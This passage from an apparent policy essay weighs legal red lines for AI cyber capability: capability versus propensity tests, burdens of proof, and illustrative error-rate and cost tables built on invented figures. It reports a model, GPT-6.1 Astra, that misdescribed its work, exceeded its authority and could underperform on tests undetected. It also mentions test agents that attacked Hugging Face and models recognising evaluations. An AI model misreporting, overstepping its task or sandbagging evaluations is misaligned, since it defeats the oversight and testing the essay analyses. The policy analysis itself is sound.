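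"Operate" should cover not only public release but any internal use that gives a model access to real systems, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. It should exclude tests in a sealed environment, because otherwise nobody could lawfully find out whether a model was over the red line. This exclusion looks workable, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access.

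The regulator would also have to decide whether to test a model with its filters on or off. Customers use the model with filters, but a thief would get it without them, and the filters could also fail. The 29.2% figure for Astra is alarming if the rule concerns the model without filters, but it doesn't measure how often the released product would do the same.

The words "uses that capability" mirror the requirement that a person carrying a knife intend to do harm with it. With that wording, GPT-6.1 Astra might have fallen outside the red line. Its reported faults were misdescribing its work and exceeding its authority, and neither need involve hacking. A regulator who had to prove a propensity to hack might therefore lose, even though OpenAI itself thought the model unfit for release. A red line based on a broader propensity, such as ignoring the limits of a task, would cover the model. It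 would also cover a model that only tidied a folder nobody had asked it to touch, so the drafter would need to exclude trivial cases.

The four drafts would treat Astra differently. A line based on capability alone would have kept it from the defenders who use it to repair software. If the regulator had to prove both elements, it would have to persuade a court or tribunal that AISI's simulation was a better guide than OpenAI's own tests. If the rule presumed propensity, OpenAI would have to rebut that simulation. The graded version is closest to what happened, although OpenAI itself chose the safeguards and decided that the evidence of propensity wasn't bad enough for a halt.

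The graded version also has a fallback, like the charge of simple possession in a cannabis case. If the regulator can't prove a model's propensity, the company still has to guard the weights and monitor what the model does. If the red line instead required proof of both elements, the company would have no duties when the regulator failed to prove one.

### How often each rule would be wrong

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of requiring both capability and propensity. Suppose a capability test detects 95% of models with the dangerous capability and wrongly flags 10% of models without it. A propensity test detects 60% of models with the harmful propensity and wrongly flags 5% of models without it. Suppose also that the tests' errors are independent, so the second test is no more likely to miss a model that the first test missed.

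If the rule stops a model only when both tests are positive, it catches 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of the models that have both traits. If one positive test is enough, it misses such a model only when both tests do, which happens 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of the time, so it catches 98%. The same method gives the false alarm rates.

| What the model is really like | Stopped if both tests must be positive | Stopped if either is enough | Stopped on the capability test alone |
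|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and inclined | 57% | 98% | 95% |
| Capable, not inclined | 4.75% | 95.25% | 95% |
| Inclined, not capable | 6% | 64% | 10% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 14.5% | 10% |

Requiring positive results on both tests protects harmless models very well, but it catches only 57% of dangerous ones. Nearly all the misses come from the propensity test, which is the weaker of the two. Improving it from 60% to 80% would raise the share caught to 76%, while improving the capability test from 95% to 100% would raise it only to 60%.

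Which rule is better depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and S the cost of stopping a harmless one. Suppose also that a share p of all models have both traits and the rest have neither. Accepting either test catches an extra 41% of the dangerous models (98% minus 57%) and stops an extra 14% of the harmless ones (14.5% minus 0.5%). It is therefore the cheaper rule if

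0.41 × p × M > 0.14 × (1 − p) × S

If 1% of models are dangerous, requiring both capability and propensity is a mistake only if missing a dangerous model is at least 34 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% are dangerous, three times is enough. Requiring both might well be right for a model that could only help with petty fraud, but a ratio of 34 is easy to believe for one that could shut down hospitals across a country.

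### Capable models that mean no harm

That comparison leaves out the models that a cyber red line would mostly affect, which have the capability but no propensity to misuse it. These models fare much worse, as the table shows. If meeting either test is enough to stop a model, the rule stops more than 95% of them, so it is practically a ban on capable models.

A presumption could be a compromise, but only if rebutting it requires more than one clean result. If a company could rebut it by passing a yes-or-no propensity test once, the rule would stop a model only when it tested positive for both capability and propensity. Shifting the burden of proof would then change nothing, because the result would be the same as under a rule that requires both.

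The burden of proof matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the company's model has to pass five different propensity tests, each as accurate as the first. A dangerous model would pass all five only 1% of the time (0.4⁵), and a harmless one 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A regulator who had to prove propensity could hardly rely on one bad result in five, because 23% of harmless models would produce at least one. Under a presumption of propensity, one bad result would be enough to count against the company because it leaves the matter in doubt.

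To compare the rules, suppose that 1,000 models have the capability, that 10 of them are also inclined to misuse it, and that stopping a harmless model costs $1 billion. For the graded version, suppose also that the safeguards cost $100 million per model and prevent 90% of the harm a dangerous model would do, and that the company halts a model only after one positive propensity test.

| Rule | Dangerous models not stopped, out of 10 | Harmless models stopped, out of 990 | Total cost if each dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm | Total cost if it would do $10 trillion |
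|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both elements proved, one propensity test | 4.3 | 47 | $477 billion | $43.0 trillion |
| Propensity presumed, five clean tests needed | 0.6 | 213 | $272 billion | $6.2 trillion |
| Graded duties | 4.3, of which 3.8 have safeguards | 47 | $224 billion | $8.9 trillion |
| Capability alone | 0.5 | 941 | $991 billion | $5.9 trillion |
| Either test enough | 0.2 | 943 | $963 billion | $2.9 trillion |

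With harms of $100 billion, graded duties are the cheapest, and a ban on capability costs almost as much as having no rule, which would cost $1 trillion. With harms of $10 trillion, the rule that stops nearly everything is the cheapest. The ranking in the first column would change if the safeguards prevented less than about 77% of the harm, because the presumption would then cost less than graded duties.

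The presumption looks good here because the example assumes that the five tests fail independently, which is its least realistic assumption. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise others of the same kind. If every dangerous model that fooled one test fooled all five, the presumption would miss 4.3 of the 10, the same as requiring both, and would still stop 213 harmless models. Its cost would rise to $643 billion, making it worse than requiring both. Five versions of one test are therefore worth much less than five kinds of evidence, such as behaviour in tests, records of real use and measurements taken inside the model.

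The two original tests may not fail independently either. Astra could do badly on purpose without being detected, which suggests that a model could hide a capability as well as a propensity. If the propensity test missed every dangerous model that the capability test missed, requiring a positive result on only one of the tests would catch 95% of dangerous models instead of 98%.

Any of these rules could apply different burdens of proof to different decisions. OpenAI already resolves doubt against the model when stopping a single task would do little harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that sends the most serious alerts to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A wrong pause wastes some computing time, so the company can tolerate many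 of them. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is far more disruptive, and a regulator could reasonably want better evidence before ordering it.

### Would developers stop looking?

A combined line might give a developer a reason to know as little as possible about its model's propensities. In the example, a company that tests a dangerous model faces a 57% chance of having to stop it. If neither the company nor anyone else runs a propensity test, the chance is zero. A company could lower its chance of having to stop the model without hiding anything, just by spending its testing budget on something else.

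The survey of twenty jurisdictions suggests that the risk is real. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, 90 of which allow or require the company or agency to assess itself. More than half of the 127 prohibitions don't specify how a breach would be detected. Cost also gives companies a reason to neglect monitoring. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

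Lawsuits could make the problem worse. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says that 80 incidents show a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state may have a good case, but other companies will notice that a prosecutor can use a careful record of a model's misbehaviour as evidence.

In British drug law, the defence for unknowing couriers fails if they had reason to suspect the truth. An AI rule could work in the same way. Once a model has the specified capability, its developer has reason to check what the model does with it, so the regulator could treat a missing propensity test as a failed one. The regulator would then presume harmful propensity if a company hadn't done the tests, but would still have to prove it if the company had.

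This removes the reward for not testing, but creates one for testing badly. A company could run several tests and submit only the best result. If each test detects 60% of harmful propensities, a dangerous model has a 40% chance of passing one test, but a 78% chance of passing at least one of three. The company could also choose tests that the model is likely to recognise. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the tests, or make companies register their tests beforehand and report every result.

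Outside evaluators are the other obvious answer, and OpenAI has begun to use them. In November it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part is close to an inquiry into intent. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard testing can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

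Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo's team has six people and four months. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are much better than self-assessment, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, so a red line that relied on this evidence would have to make the access compulsory.

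A regulator could also protect companies that report harmful propensities in their models. If a developer reports one within a few days of discovering it and stops the affected work, the regulator might not be allowed to use the report itself to fine the company. The protection shouldn't cover a company that knowingly keeps operating a model with a harmful propensity.

The objection also applies to a line based on capability alone, which rewards a developer for not looking for capabilities. It applies to graded duties too, because the developer of a capable model has to pay for safeguards in any case, and testing for propensity can only add to its burden. The regulator could correct this by relaxing some access restrictions when outside evaluators find good evidence of harmless behaviour, while still requiring the developer to protect the model's weights.
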